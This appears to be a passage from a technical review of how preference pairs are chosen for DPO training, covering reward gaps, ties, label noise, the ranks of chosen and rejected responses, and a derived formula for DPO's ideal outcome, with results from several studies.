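Choosing pairs for their large observed gap, d + ζ, pushes the weights up and offsets the shrinkage, an effect Deng and colleagues call parameter inflation. The logistic curve is nearly flat where the gap is large, so an error there seldom reverses the preference. Selecting for a large d + ζ also favours pairs in which ζ happens to be positive, so the selected pairs appear more decisive than they are.

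Removing all the close pairs removes noise, but it also removes much of what limits the growth of the weights. If every selected pair has a clear winner that the features can predict, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and Deng and colleagues say that training then needs regularisation or early stopping. This is a particular concern when labels come from sorting scores, because each pair then has a single fixed label. The weights are then limited only by contradictions between pairs, which arise when similar differences in wording receive opposite labels.

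Experiments that deliberately flip labels are consistent with shrinkage. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, randomly swapped the chosen and rejected responses in some training pairs. On film reviews, models trained with 10% or 30% of the labels flipped moved away from the reference model and gained reward more slowly than a model trained on the original labels. When 40% of the labels were flipped, lowering β, which lets the model move further from the reference, did not restore the lost performance.

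For dialogue, Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on a public set of about 170,000 conversations. Preference accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the trained model's implicit reward is higher for the preferred response. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the dataset's chosen response.

| Labels flipped | Preference accuracy | Win rate |
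|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.63% | 54.36% |
| 10% | 62.27% | not reported |
| 20% | 61.28% | not reported |
| 30% | 58.54% | not reported |
| 40% | 55.23% | 49.00% |

Raising the share of flipped labels from 0 to 20% lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and raising it to 40% lowered accuracy by another 6.1. The dataset presumably contained some wrong labels before any were flipped, so the true error rates are higher than the table shows.

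These flips were spread evenly over all the pairs, including those with an obvious winner. A real scorer makes most of its mistakes on close pairs, where confusing the two responses matters less. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) imitates this kind of error in a related setting, where each label marks which of two preferences is stronger. It flips labels more often when the two strengths are similar, and describes this as more realistic than uniform noise. The losses that Wu and colleagues measured may therefore differ from those that the same number of flips would cause in head-to-tail data.

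### Training on the widest, the narrowest or all pairs

Chen and colleagues, whose four-image example appears above, directly tested the effect of the gap in diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step. The probability of a finished image is too hard to compute, so the adapted DPO loss compares how well the trained and reference models remove noise from the chosen and rejected images.

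For each prompt, Chen and colleagues generated four images and scored them with ImageReward, a reward model for images. They trained one model on the pair with the widest score gap, a second on the pair with the narrowest gap, and a third on all six possible pairs. Training on the widest pairs gave the fastest progress and the best final result. Training on the narrowest pairs gave what they call "sluggish improvement", and training on all the pairs came in between.

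The test isolates the gap better than most, since the pairs for all three models came from the same candidate sets. However, Chen and colleagues report the results only as curves on a graph and do not say how many times they repeated the runs. The model trained on all pairs also had six times as many pairs per prompt as the others, so it differed from them in the amount of data as well as the average gap. Although Chen and colleagues say in their abstract that marginal differences can degrade DPO, the model trained on the narrowest pairs did improve, but slowly. In experiments on text, Xiao and colleagues likewise found that small-gap pairs did poorly but never made a model worse than it had been before DPO.

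With four candidates, head-to-tail pairing would use the widest pair (1–4) and the middle pair (2–3), which is often the narrowest. The experiment did not test that combination. The intermediate result for all six pairs suggests that adding close pairs to the widest one could slow training, but head-to-tail pairing would leave out four of those six pairs (1–2, 1–3, 2–4 and 3–4).

### Tied pairs in standard DPO

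The most detailed evidence about close pairs comes from *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), which modified the loss to allow for ties and also examined how they affect ordinary DPO. For translation, a model produced 32 translations of each source sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic metric, scored them against a reference translation. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, in which the slightly higher-scoring one still counted as the winner. Half of the combined training set therefore consisted of near-ties labeled with a winner.

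In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, the best model on every task was one trained on clear pairs alone. Adding the tied pairs lowered performance at nearly every distance from the reference model, and it also kept the trained model closer to the reference. A formula for the ideal outcome of DPO explains why. If γ is the true probability that judges prefer the chosen response, the ideal model satisfies:

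π*(y⁺ | x) / π*(y⁻ | x) = [π_ref(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] · [γ / (1 − γ)]^(1/β)

For a tie, γ is one half and the last factor is 1, so the ratio between the two probabilities should stay the same as in the reference model. The effect was weaker in the summarisation experiment, where ties made up about 15% of the data, than in translation.

The training records from Chinese–English translation show both effects. When the model trained only on clear pairs, implicit margins grew throughout the epoch. With ties added, the margins on tied pairs barely moved. The ties also made the margins on clear pairs grow much less, as the shrinkage argument predicts.

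These ties were closer than most pairs in a head-to-tail dataset would be. The procedure picked the pair with the smallest difference out of the 496 possible pairs among 32 versions of a sentence. The experiment also added the ties to the clear pairs, doubling the total, instead of replacing clear pairs with ties. It shows what a large share of near-ties does to DPO, but it does not measure the harm done when one pair in four is close.

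Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, kept the training set at 20,000 pairs and varied the share of ties from 0 to 30%. They counted two UltraFeedback responses as tied if their quality scores were identical. In one tied pair, the prompt is a question about Ninette de Valois's occupation. Both responses say that she was a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet, and GPT-4 gave both 8.5. The response marked as preferred in the dataset ends with "Confidence: 95%". A model trained on pairs like this can learn to add confidence statements.

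The results were less consistent than in the translation experiments. Mistral 7B's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, fell steadily from 6.46 to 6.14 as the share of ties rose, but Llama 3 8B's score did not fall steadily. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, Mistral's average was 66.2% without ties, 70.8% with 20% ties and 65.6% with 30%. Llama's stayed between 70.4% and 70.8%. Guo and colleagues also trained Mistral on human-labelled chatbot conversations, and its MT-Bench score rose from 5.50 to 5.71 when 17% of those pairs were ties. A moderate share of ties seems to do limited harm to standard DPO, and the effect varies with the model and the test.

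### The case for keeping close pairs

The best and worst of several responses may differ in many ways, such as accuracy, length, tone and layout, and the label does not show which difference decided the preference. Two responses of similar quality may have more in common, so their label could show more specifically what made one better. A model that already avoids obviously bad responses has little to learn from pairs in which the rejected response is obviously bad. DPO also gives such pairs a low weight once their implicit margins are large.

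In the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one judgement gives about a reward difference is proportional to σ(1 − σ), where σ is the probability that the first response is preferred. This is greatest when the two responses have equal rewards. When one response is much better, the result is predictable, so the judgement gives little information.

This argument applies only when each judgement has to be newly collected. A ranked candidate set already has its scores, so the value of a close pair depends on whether its label is right. For the innermost head-to-tail pair in the worked example, a single judge would choose the better response 57% of the time, and a developer would need about 120 judges to be 95% sure that a majority vote picks it. For a pair with a gap of 0.94, about a dozen would be enough. Even a correct label records only which response won, so it overstates a small difference.

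Theory does not clearly favour close pairs either. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) derives a smaller upper bound on DPO's training error when sampling favours pairs with both a large reward gap and a large, consistent difference in the current model's probabilities. Actual training need not follow this bound exactly, but the result agrees with the image experiment.

The research on ties supports one version of the opposing case. On held-out translations, with β = 0.1, the model trained only on clear pairs had an average implicit margin of 0.7 on tied pairs, with a standard deviation of 13.2, so it strongly favoured one of two nearly equal translations, in no consistent direction. Training with ties cut the standard deviation to 4.8. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* reports that, under a rule that declares a tie when the margin is small, the model trained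 only on clear pairs recognised 33% of ties and 87% of clear preferences, while the model trained on both recognised 62% and 72%.

The model learned from close pairs that some fine distinctions do not matter, yet its translations got worse. A developer who wants a well-calibrated preference classifier might accept that tradeoff, but most developers use DPO to improve what the model writes.

None of these experiments used close pairs with independently verified labels, so they do not rule out a benefit from close pairs that are labelled accurately. A pair can also teach a fine distinction when the gap in quality is large. For example, two solutions to a sum can be identical except for one digit, and a scorer that checks the answer will give them very different grades. Such a pair shows a specific difference, and its label is reliable because the rewards are far apart.

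### Close pairs and pairs that are hard for the model

A pair is close when the scorer gives its two responses similar grades, and hard when the model in training struggles to order them correctly. Both kinds could be called difficult, but research on "difficult" preference data often concerns hard pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), for example, measures difficulty by a gap in implicit rewards, which come from a DPO-trained model and not from an external scorer. The summarisation experiment on ties had no scores, so it also relied on implicit rewards. It first trained a model with DPO and then treated the pair with the smallest implicit margin for each prompt as tied. Some of those pairs may have been hard for the model without being close in quality.

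Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between implicit margins and external reward gaps in UltraFeedback. Pairs with a large positive implicit margin had external reward gaps of every size, including strongly negative ones. But implicit margins from models with one billion and three billion parameters correlated strongly with each other.

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how difficult preference pairs are for a model to learn. They split a preference dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on each half, and measured its loss on the other half. After three such splits, they ranked all the pairs by average loss and called those with the highest loss difficult. Different models and training runs learned the pairs in much the same order, which suggests that a pair's difficulty is stable.

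Gao and colleagues found that four models of seven to nine billion parameters did better on both datasets when the hardest pairs were left out. On UltraFeedback, training on the easiest half of the pairs raised Mistral 7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5% to 28.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. Corrected for response length, the win rate rose from 15.1% to 27.1%.

To test whether wrong labels caused the drop in performance, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. Performance still dropped, and they concluded that label noise was not the main cause. The test rules out most of the hard pairs being mislabeled, but it can't rule out near-ties, whose labels would be wrong half the time with or without the reversal.

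Two other results are stronger evidence that hard and close pairs are different. Larger models benefited from more of the hard data, with the best share of the dataset to use rising from 64% for a model with three billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. If the hard pairs were simply noisy, they should not have helped a larger model. Gao and colleagues also compared difficulty with the reward gap, as graded by the ArmoRM reward model and by GPT-4. The gaps for easy, medium and difficult pairs overlapped so much that they were a poor guide to difficulty.

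The published examples show that a pair can be hard even when its two responses are not similar in quality. One prompt asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The chosen response gives the correct total, and the rejected one miscopies the numbers and gets a different total. The label is clearly correct, but a model that cannot do the addition has trouble learning from it. This pair was near the point where adding harder data began to reduce performance. In the easiest pairs, the rejected responses were full of giggling and excited exclamations, which a model can learn to avoid without understanding the question. Among the hardest pairs, some labels appeared to be wrong.

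Leaving out hard pairs also lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which would not happen if those pairs were pure noise. Mistral 7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO, 14.5% after training on the easiest half of the data, and 28.6% after training on the easiest 60%. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the drop to answers that were correct but in the wrong format, and part to the loss of mathematical examples.

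A pair's position in a ranking partly indicates how close the two responses are in quality, but not how hard the pair is for the model. The outermost head-to-tail pair may be a correct calculation and a plausible wrong one, which a small model cannot tell apart. The innermost pair may be two equally good answers, only one of which has a list, and the model can quickly learn to favour lists.

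## Which ranks the chosen and rejected responses should come from

Two pairs can have the same reward gap but come from different parts of the ranking. One might match an excellent response with a mediocre one, and the other a mediocre response with a bad one. In 2025, two research groups trained DPO models on pairs from many positions in the ranking to see which worked best. Xiao and colleagues found that in a large candidate set, the very worst response makes a poor rejected response. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues concluded that the result depends mostly on the quality of the chosen response and much less on the quality of the rejected one.

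### Best-with-worst pairing in large candidate sets

Sampling more responses improves the best one and worsens the worst one. If the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of five responses averages μ + 1.16σ, the best of eight μ + 1.42σ, the best of 32 μ + 2.07σ and the best of 200 μ + 2.75σ. The worst response is, on average, equally far below the mean. A developer who pairs the best response with the worst should therefore get better chosen responses and more reliable labels from a larger sample.

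Xiao and colleagues trained four models this way and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2. Performance stopped improving or declined as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200. Sampling and scoring 200 responses takes 40 times as much compute as 5, so a developer using this rule could use far more compute and get an equal or weaker model.

To find a better rule, they marked seven positions on the reward distribution: the minimum, μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ, μ + 2σ and the maximum. Seven positions allow 21 pairings in which the chosen response has the higher reward, and they tested all 21. The best pairings took the rejected response from μ − 2σ. These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

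| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| μ + 2σ | μ − 2σ | 48.18% |
| Best of five | Worst of five | 45.23% |
| Maximum | Minimum | 43.11% |
| μ + 2σ | μ + σ | 34.63% |

The pairing at the top of the table beats best-with-worst pairing of five samples by about 3 points, and best-with-worst pairing of the full candidate set by about 5. Its reward gap is smaller than the gap between the maximum and minimum rewards. The pairing at the bottom takes its chosen response from the same position but uses a rejected response that is well above average, and it scores more than 13 points lower.

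In a further test with 400 samples per prompt, the chosen response was always the maximum and only the rejected response varied. Scores stayed between 48% and 49% when the rejected response was at μ, μ − σ or μ − 2σ, but dropped to 42.01% when it was the minimum.

Best-with-worst pairing also reached the lowest training loss but did not produce the best model, so comparing training losses is a bad way to choose a pairing rule. The worst of several hundred responses is usually easy to separate from the best, which lowers the loss, but the model soon has little more to learn from the pair. Because the loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, it can also fall while the chosen response loses probability.

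As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues propose using the best of all n responses as the chosen one and the worst of only five as the rejected one. The chosen response keeps improving as n grows, while the rejected one stays at about μ − 1.16σ on average. Under this rule, performance continued to rise with more samples. The rejected response's average position is within the range where the 400-sample test found little difference, although μ − 2σ did best among the 21 pairings. The rule is also simple to apply because it doesn't require estimating μ or σ for every prompt.

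Head-to-tail pairing would produce three of the 21 pairings: the maximum with the minimum, μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ, and μ + σ with μ − σ. A normal distribution is symmetric, so responses equally far from the two ends of the ranking are about equally far from the mean. With 200 responses, μ + 2σ and μ − 2σ correspond to roughly ranks 5 and 196, and μ + σ and μ − σ to roughly ranks 32 and 169. A head-to-tail dataset would contain all of these pairs together, but each model in the experiment trained on only one kind, so the results do not show how well the mixture would work. They do suggest that the outermost pair in a very large set is not the most useful one.

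### Changing one side of the pair at a time

Pan and colleagues started from a Llama 3.1 8B model that had had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They took 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a public set of human-written conversations, and 41,633 from UltraFeedback. For each prompt they collected five responses, mostly from existing datasets and other models, and used a reward model to label them best, high, medium, low and worst.

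One group of experiments always used the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected response. The other always used the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen response. The table shows the average reward scores for UltraFeedback and the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Each win rate is an average over three training runs. The model's win rate before DPO was 12.7%.

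| Chosen / rejected | Chosen score | Rejected score | Gap | Win rate, UltraFeedback | Win rate, Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | −0.93 | −8.54 | 7.61 | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best / low | −0.93 | −4.90 | 3.97 | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best / medium | −0.93 | −4.18 | 3.25 | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best / high | −0.93 | −3.22 | 2.29 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High / worst | −3.22 | −8.54 | 5.32 | 30.9% | 17.4% |
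| Medium / worst | −4.18 | −8.54 | 4.36 | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low / worst | −4.90 | −8.54 | 3.64 | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On UltraFeedback, replacing low-scoring chosen responses with the best ones raised the average chosen score by 3.97 and the win rate by 10.7 points. Replacing high-scoring rejected responses with the worst ones lowered the average rejected score by 5.32 but raised the win rate by only 2.9 points. Training on pairs of best and high responses also gave a better model than training on pairs of high and worst responses, although the average score gap in the best and high pairs was less than half as large.

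The effect was weaker on other tests. On GSM8K, a mathematics test, all seven UltraFeedback models scored between 78.6% and 80.8%, so the choice of positions hardly mattered. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions, every Open Assistant model did worse than before DPO. The model trained on low and worst responses dropped the most, from 74.3% to 66.5%.

Because a better chosen response also widens the gap between chosen and rejected scores, Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. With gaps of about 3.5, raising the average chosen score from −5.15 to −2.98 improved the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. With gaps of about 1.4, raising it from −6.59 to −3.56 improved the win rate from 21.3% to 28.4%. When they kept the chosen responses identical and changed only the rejected ones, widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the win rate by 1.4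 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised it by 0.8.

In another experiment, the chosen responses stayed fixed while the model generated new rejected responses during training. Pan and colleagues show mathematically that, when β is small, DPO in this setting is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a pull towards the reference model. This is because the rejected responses are sampled from the current model, and lowering the probability of such samples has no effect on average while all pairs have equal weight. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO reached 37.6%, and supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses reached 35.8%. On Open Assistant 2, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%.

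The chosen response's rank mattered more than the rejected response's in these experiments, partly because several models and people wrote the responses. A higher tier may therefore also mean a stronger author, and the trained model can gain by imitating it. When all the candidates come from the model in training, it can already write the chosen response, so it gains less from imitation and the contrast with the rejected response may matter more.

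### Comparing the two results

Xiao and colleagues call the position of the rejected response crucial, while Pan and colleagues find that its quality has a limited effect. Much of this apparent conflict comes from the different sizes of the candidate sets. The worst of five responses is about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 400 is about three below. Pan and colleagues never used a rejected response as extreme as the one that reduced performance in the 400-sample test.

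The two groups got similar results over the range they both tested. Moving the rejected response between the mean and μ − 2σ changed the win rate by about a point in the 400-sample test, and moving it between the low and medium tiers changed the win rate by 0.3 points or less in the other experiments. Neither group found that the model steadily improves as the rejected response gets worse.

The two studies' results differ more when the rejected response is good. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost over 13 points when the rejected response moved from μ − 2σ to μ + σ, but Pan and colleagues saw a drop of only 2.9 points on UltraFeedback when they took rejected responses from the high tier. Their drop may be smaller because the model could still learn by imitating the chosen responses. Responses from different models may also remain easier to tell apart than two good responses from one model. Neither group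 tested these explanations.

An older experiment, in *RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024), falls between the two in number of candidates, with 16 responses per prompt sampled from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. It paired the best response with either the worst or a random one of the other 15. The prompts came from two datasets, each with its own reward model: 10,300 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 12,193 from WebGPT, a question-answering dataset. GPT-4 judged the results on MT-Bench and on 300 questions from an earlier version of AlpacaEval.

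| Training data | MT-Bench, Anthropic | AlpacaEval, Anthropic | MT-Bench, WebGPT | AlpacaEval, WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.12 | 60.20% | 5.12 | 60.20% |
| Best with worst | 5.34 | 72.48% | 5.24 | 69.17% |
| Best with random | 5.07 | 70.00% | 5.04 | 69.90% |
| Best response only, fine-tuning | 4.84 | 60.20% | 5.15 | 68.17% |

Khaki and colleagues say that best-with-worst pairing is consistently better than random pairing, and suggest that a random rejected response is sometimes good enough to make training noisy. Pan and colleagues cite the same experiment as showing that the two rules perform similarly. The AlpacaEval results fit Pan and colleagues' reading, because each has a standard error of about 2.6 points and a different rule scores higher on each of the two datasets. On MT-Bench, best-with-worst pairing leads by 0.27 on one dataset and 0.20 on the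 other, and random pairing falls slightly below the starting model. The MT-Bench scores have no standard errors, so they are only modest evidence for best-with-worst pairing.

With 16 responses, the worst averages about μ − 1.8σ, and the 15 responses other than the best average just below μ. Both averages are in the range where Xiao and colleagues found little difference between rejected responses. But if the rejected response is picked at random from those 15, one pair in five will have a rejected response from the top quarter, because three of the 15 are ranked 2nd, 3rd or 4th.

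The last row of the table shows the results of imitating the best response without a rejected one. On the Anthropic prompts, this left the AlpacaEval score unchanged, while DPO on the best and worst responses raised it by 12 points. On WebGPT, imitation alone did almost as well as DPO. Having a rejected response can therefore make a large difference even when its exact rank does not, at least when the model writes the candidates.

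### The distribution that DPO aims for

Pan and colleagues also derive a formula for the best possible result of DPO from the chosen and rejected responses. For a given prompt, let π_w(y) be the probability that a chosen response is y, and π_l(y) the probability that a rejected response is y. If training could minimise the loss completely, the model would be:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [π_w(y) / π_l(y)]^(1/β)

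The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". A response gains probability if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, and loses probability if it is less common.

The reason becomes clear with two responses, a and b. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws, the data contain "a beats b" with frequency π_w(a)π_l(b) and "b beats a" with frequency π_w(b)π_l(a). The loss on these two comparisons is lowest when the implicit margin equals the logarithm of the ratio between the frequencies:

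m = log [π_w(a) / π_l(a)] − log [π_w(b) / π_l(b)]

The implicit reward of each response is therefore log(π_w/π_l), up to a constant. Substituting this reward for r in the usual DPO formula, which multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β), gives the result above. The argument does not require the preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose one response is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, and another is equally common in both. With β = 1, the ideal model doubles the first response's probability relative to the second. With β = 0.1, it multiplies that relative probability by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, π_l cancels π_ref and the ideal model reproduces the distribution of chosen responses exactly. Pan and colleagues use this case to argue that the chosen responses set the limit on what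 DPO can achieve.

Rejected responses still matter in the formula, since π_l is one of the two terms in the ratio. But the paper argues that two very different sets of rejected responses can give similar results if they differ mainly in regions where chosen responses are rare. For example, it should matter little whether the rejected responses are poor or terrible if the chosen ones are neither.

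### The formula applied to pairing rules

The formula can be used to compare pairing rules if each response is described by its quality percentile, u, the share of the model's possible responses to the prompt that have a lower true reward. A response with u = 0.9 is better than 90% of what the model would write. Suppose the scorer makes no mistakes and there are no ties, so each of the N candidates is equally likely to fall at any percentile.

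A response at percentile u is the best of N if all the other N−1 responses are worse, which has probability u^(N−1). It is the worst if they are all better, which has probability (1−u)^(N−1). For best-with-worst pairing, the ratio of chosen to rejected frequency is therefore:

π_w / π_l = [u / (1 − u)]^(N−1)

Under all-pairs construction, the response meets one random opponent at a time. It wins with probability u and loses with probability 1−u, whatever N is:

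π_w / π_l = u / (1 − u)

Under head-to-tail pairing, a response is chosen if it lands in the upper half of the ranking, which happens when at least N/2 of the other responses are worse. Otherwise it is rejected. If Bin(N−1, u) stands for the number of the other responses that are worse, a binomial random variable, then:

π_w / π_l = P(Bin(N−1, u) ≥ N/2) / P(Bin(N−1, u) ≤ N/2 − 1)

For N = 8 and u = 0.9, the ratio is about 4.8 million for best-with-worst pairing, 366 for head-to-tail pairing and 9 for all-pairs construction. The ratio for a median response is 1 under all three rules, so these figures also measure how strongly each rule favours a response at the 90th percentile over a median one.

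The same method works for the other rules. The table's fourth column compares the ratio at the 90th percentile with the ratio at the median. The last two columns give π_w − π_l as a density over percentiles, which shows how strongly an average pair pushes a response up or down at the first training step.

| Rule, N = 8 | Average chosen percentile | Average rejected percentile | Ratio, 90th against median | First push at the 90th | First push at the 10th |
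|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best with worst | 89 | 11 | 4.8 million | +3.83 | −3.83 |
| Top 2 with bottom 2 | 83 | 17 | 133,000 | +3.40 | −3.40 |
| Head-to-tail | 72 | 28 | 366 | +1.99 | −1.99 |
| Offset | 72 | 28 | 366 | +1.99 | −1.99 |
| Best with a random other | 89 | 44 | 116 | +3.23 | −1.14 |
| All pairs | 67 | 33 | 9 | +1.60 | −1.60 |
| Neighbours in rank | 56 | 44 | 1.5 | +0.42 | −0.42 |

The average chosen response is at the 89th percentile under best-with-worst pairing, the 72nd under head-to-tail pairing and the 67th under all-pairs construction. If chosen quality matters as much as Pan and colleagues found, head-to-tail pairing is at a disadvantage to best-with-worst pairing here. Their experiments covered a wider range of quality than one model usually produces, so they cannot show how much a drop from the 89th to the 72nd percentile would matter. The rejected responses look less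 worrying. In the worked example with eight scores, head-to-tail pairing rejects responses between 0.15 and 1.42 standard deviations below the mean, which avoids both the above-average responses and the extreme minimum.

Changing the pairing rule has some of the same effect as changing β. The formula raises the ratio to the power 1/β, and the best-with-worst ratio is the all-pairs ratio raised to the power N−1. With eight responses, best-with-worst pairing at β = 0.7 has the same ideal result as all-pairs construction at β = 0.1. Head-to-tail pairing has no exact equivalent, but between the 10th and 90th percentiles its ratio is close to the all-pairs ratio raised to a power between 2.2 and 2.7. A fair experiment should tune β separately for each rule, because otherwise an advantage due to β may look like an advantage of the rule.

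### What the formula leaves out

The derivation assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are independent. None of these rules satisfies that assumption exactly, because both responses come from the same ranking and the chosen one always ranks higher. Drawing the two responses independently from each rule's distributions for N = 8 would make the chosen response worse than the rejected one in 1 of 6 pairs for all-pairs construction, 1 of 18 for head-to-tail pairing and 1 of 12,870 for best-with-worst pairing. The formula relies on these reversed pairs to limit the margins, but a perfectly sorted ranking never produces them.

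Even if the assumption held, training would not reach the ideal model. At the usual β of 0.1, the all-pairs ratio of 9 becomes 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, and the other ratios become far larger. No rule in the table ever rejects the best response the model could write, so the formula puts essentially all the probability at the top of the quality scale. Real training stops long before that, after one or a few passes through the data. The ratios are more useful for measuring how steeply each rule favours good responses than for predicting the finished model.

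With 16 candidates, pairing the best response with the worst favours the 90th percentile over the median by a factor of about 206 trillion. The factor is about 8,500 when the best is paired with a random response. Yet the models trained in the experiment by Khaki and colleagues performed similarly under both methods. Pan and colleagues treat that similarity as support for their theory, but their argument about regions where chosen responses are rare does not cover this case, because the two sets of rejected responses differ greatly where chosen responses are common.

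The first training step gives a better explanation. All pairs have equal weight at that step, so the average push on a response depends on the difference π_w − π_l, not the ratio. With 16 candidates, pairing the best response with the worst gives a push of 13.8 at the 99th percentile and −3.3 at the 10th. Pairing the best with a random response gives 13.6 and −1.1. The two rules therefore raise excellent responses almost equally and differ mainly in how hard they push down poor ones.

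The formula also gives the same result for head-to-tail and offset pairing, because both split the ranking into the same two halves and so have the same π_w and π_l. Their gradients are also identical at the first step if the developer processes all the pairs together. The pairs have equal weights at that point, so the gradient adds a term for each chosen response and subtracts one for each rejected response, regardless of how the responses were paired. The gradients differ only once some implicit margins grow faster than others and the weights start to differ.

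The formula also doesn't predict the decline that Xiao and colleagues observed. As N grows, the exponent N−1 makes best-with-worst pairing favour good responses increasingly steeply. The calculation doesn't make the lowest of 400 responses a worse choice of rejected response than one at μ − 2σ. The decline must come from scorer error or from how a real model learns from a limited number of pairs, both of which the formula leaves out.

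### Sources of rejected responses in 2026 research

Research from 2026 examines what kind of mistake a rejected response contains and which model wrote it, as well as its score. Much of this work uses mathematics and programming tasks, where a checker can confirm the label even if the two responses look similar in quality.

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to give wrong answers to mathematical problems through plausible reasoning, then pairs these answers with correct ones. A reward model gave the plausible answers nearly the same scores as correct answers. The distance between their score distribution and that of correct answers was 1.12, compared with 3.70 for ordinary wrong answers. DPO worked better with the plausible answers. The ordinary ones mostly contained obvious logical errors, which a model can learn to avoid without getting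 better at mathematics.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) also argues on theoretical grounds for rejected solutions that are close to the correct one, because they make the model refine particular steps. If a method samples 16 solutions and pairs the best with a random wrong one, the two may differ so much that the model learns surface patterns instead. The paper also warns that some chosen solutions may be wrong. If the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, sampling more solutions raises the share of false positives among the newly added training examples.

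Harder examples seem to help only up to a point. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) trains a model to fill gaps in programs, using made-up wrong completions sorted by how often they pass for real ones. Training on 5,000 easy examples produced exactly correct completions 32.7% of the time, compared with 37.4% for 5,000 medium examples and 37.7% for 5,000 hard ones. Most of the gain came from import statements. For the other types of error, exact matches levelled off after the medium level, and similarity to the correct text fell slightly at the hard level.

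A scorer can still help when correctness is already known. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) always paired a correct chosen response with an incorrect rejected one. One version picked both at random, and another picked them using the model's own quality judgements. As the margin between chosen and rejected responses grew during training, the self-judged pairs kept improving test performance for longer than the random pairs did. The two versions differed in both their chosen and rejected responses, so the comparison does not show which was responsible.

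### Likelihood and the choice of model

Cai and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence that rejected responses matter even when the chosen ones stay the same. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, first on a stronger model's correct solutions and then with DPO. For each model size, they kept the prompts, chosen responses and training settings the same and varied only the rejected responses, all of which were verified to be wrong. On programming tasks, rejected responses from smaller models worked better than the trained model's own failures in all 18 combinations they tested.

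Gradually replacing the 14-billion-parameter model's own failures with those of a one-billion-parameter Llama model raised the share of correct programs from 59.73% to 63.28%. Using rejected responses from a three-billion-parameter Qwen model instead of the 14-billion-parameter model's own improved results by 3.1 points in programming and 1.9 in mathematics. Generating responses with smaller models also takes less compute, an estimated 0.9% to 50.1% as much.

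The benefit came partly from general features of the wrong programs. For the three larger models, DPO did little better than further fine-tuning on the chosen responses when Cai and colleagues replaced the rejected responses with gibberish of the same length. Real programs reassigned to the wrong prompts beat gibberish at every model size, by as much as 1.28 points, and so did programs with their words and symbols shuffled. A rejected response can therefore be too poor to help much, but it can help without being almost correct.

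This may help explain why the worst of several hundred samples was a weak choice for the rejected response in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. If that sample is often broken or irrelevant, it is closer to the gibberish than to an ordinary bad answer. The model would then learn mainly from the chosen response, though it could still improve substantially.

Cai and colleagues also found that a rejected response worked better if the reference model gave it a low probability. To isolate the effect of probability, they sampled eight wrong programs per prompt from one source model and selected either the more likely or the less likely ones. They kept a prompt only if the selected programs passed the same fraction of tests and had similar lengths. With a 1.5-billion-parameter source model, training with the less likely programs led to 63.14% accuracy, compared with 61.88% for the more likely ones.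 The less likely programs also did better for every other source.

In a score-based ranking, two responses with the same reward get adjacent ranks even if the model would write one often and the other almost never. None of the rules in the table uses this likelihood, though a developer could use it to choose between responses with nearly equal scores.

The likelihood result is compatible with the case for plausible wrong answers if the most useful rejected responses are recognisable attempts at the task that the reference model would not often produce. An answer from a different model can be plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader or gets a high score from a reward model, and still be unlikely under the reference model. No experiment has tested this explanation by varying plausibility and likelihood separately.

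Other evidence favours including some responses from the model being trained. Pan and colleagues kept their best chosen responses and replaced 10% of the low-tier rejected ones with responses from that model. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger difference than any change in the rejected tier had produced. Replacing 20% gave 39.2%. Their published procedure also allows a new response to become the chosen one if it scores higher than the original, so the gain may not come entirely from the new rejected responses. Still, the source of the responses affected the win rate separately from their quality tier.

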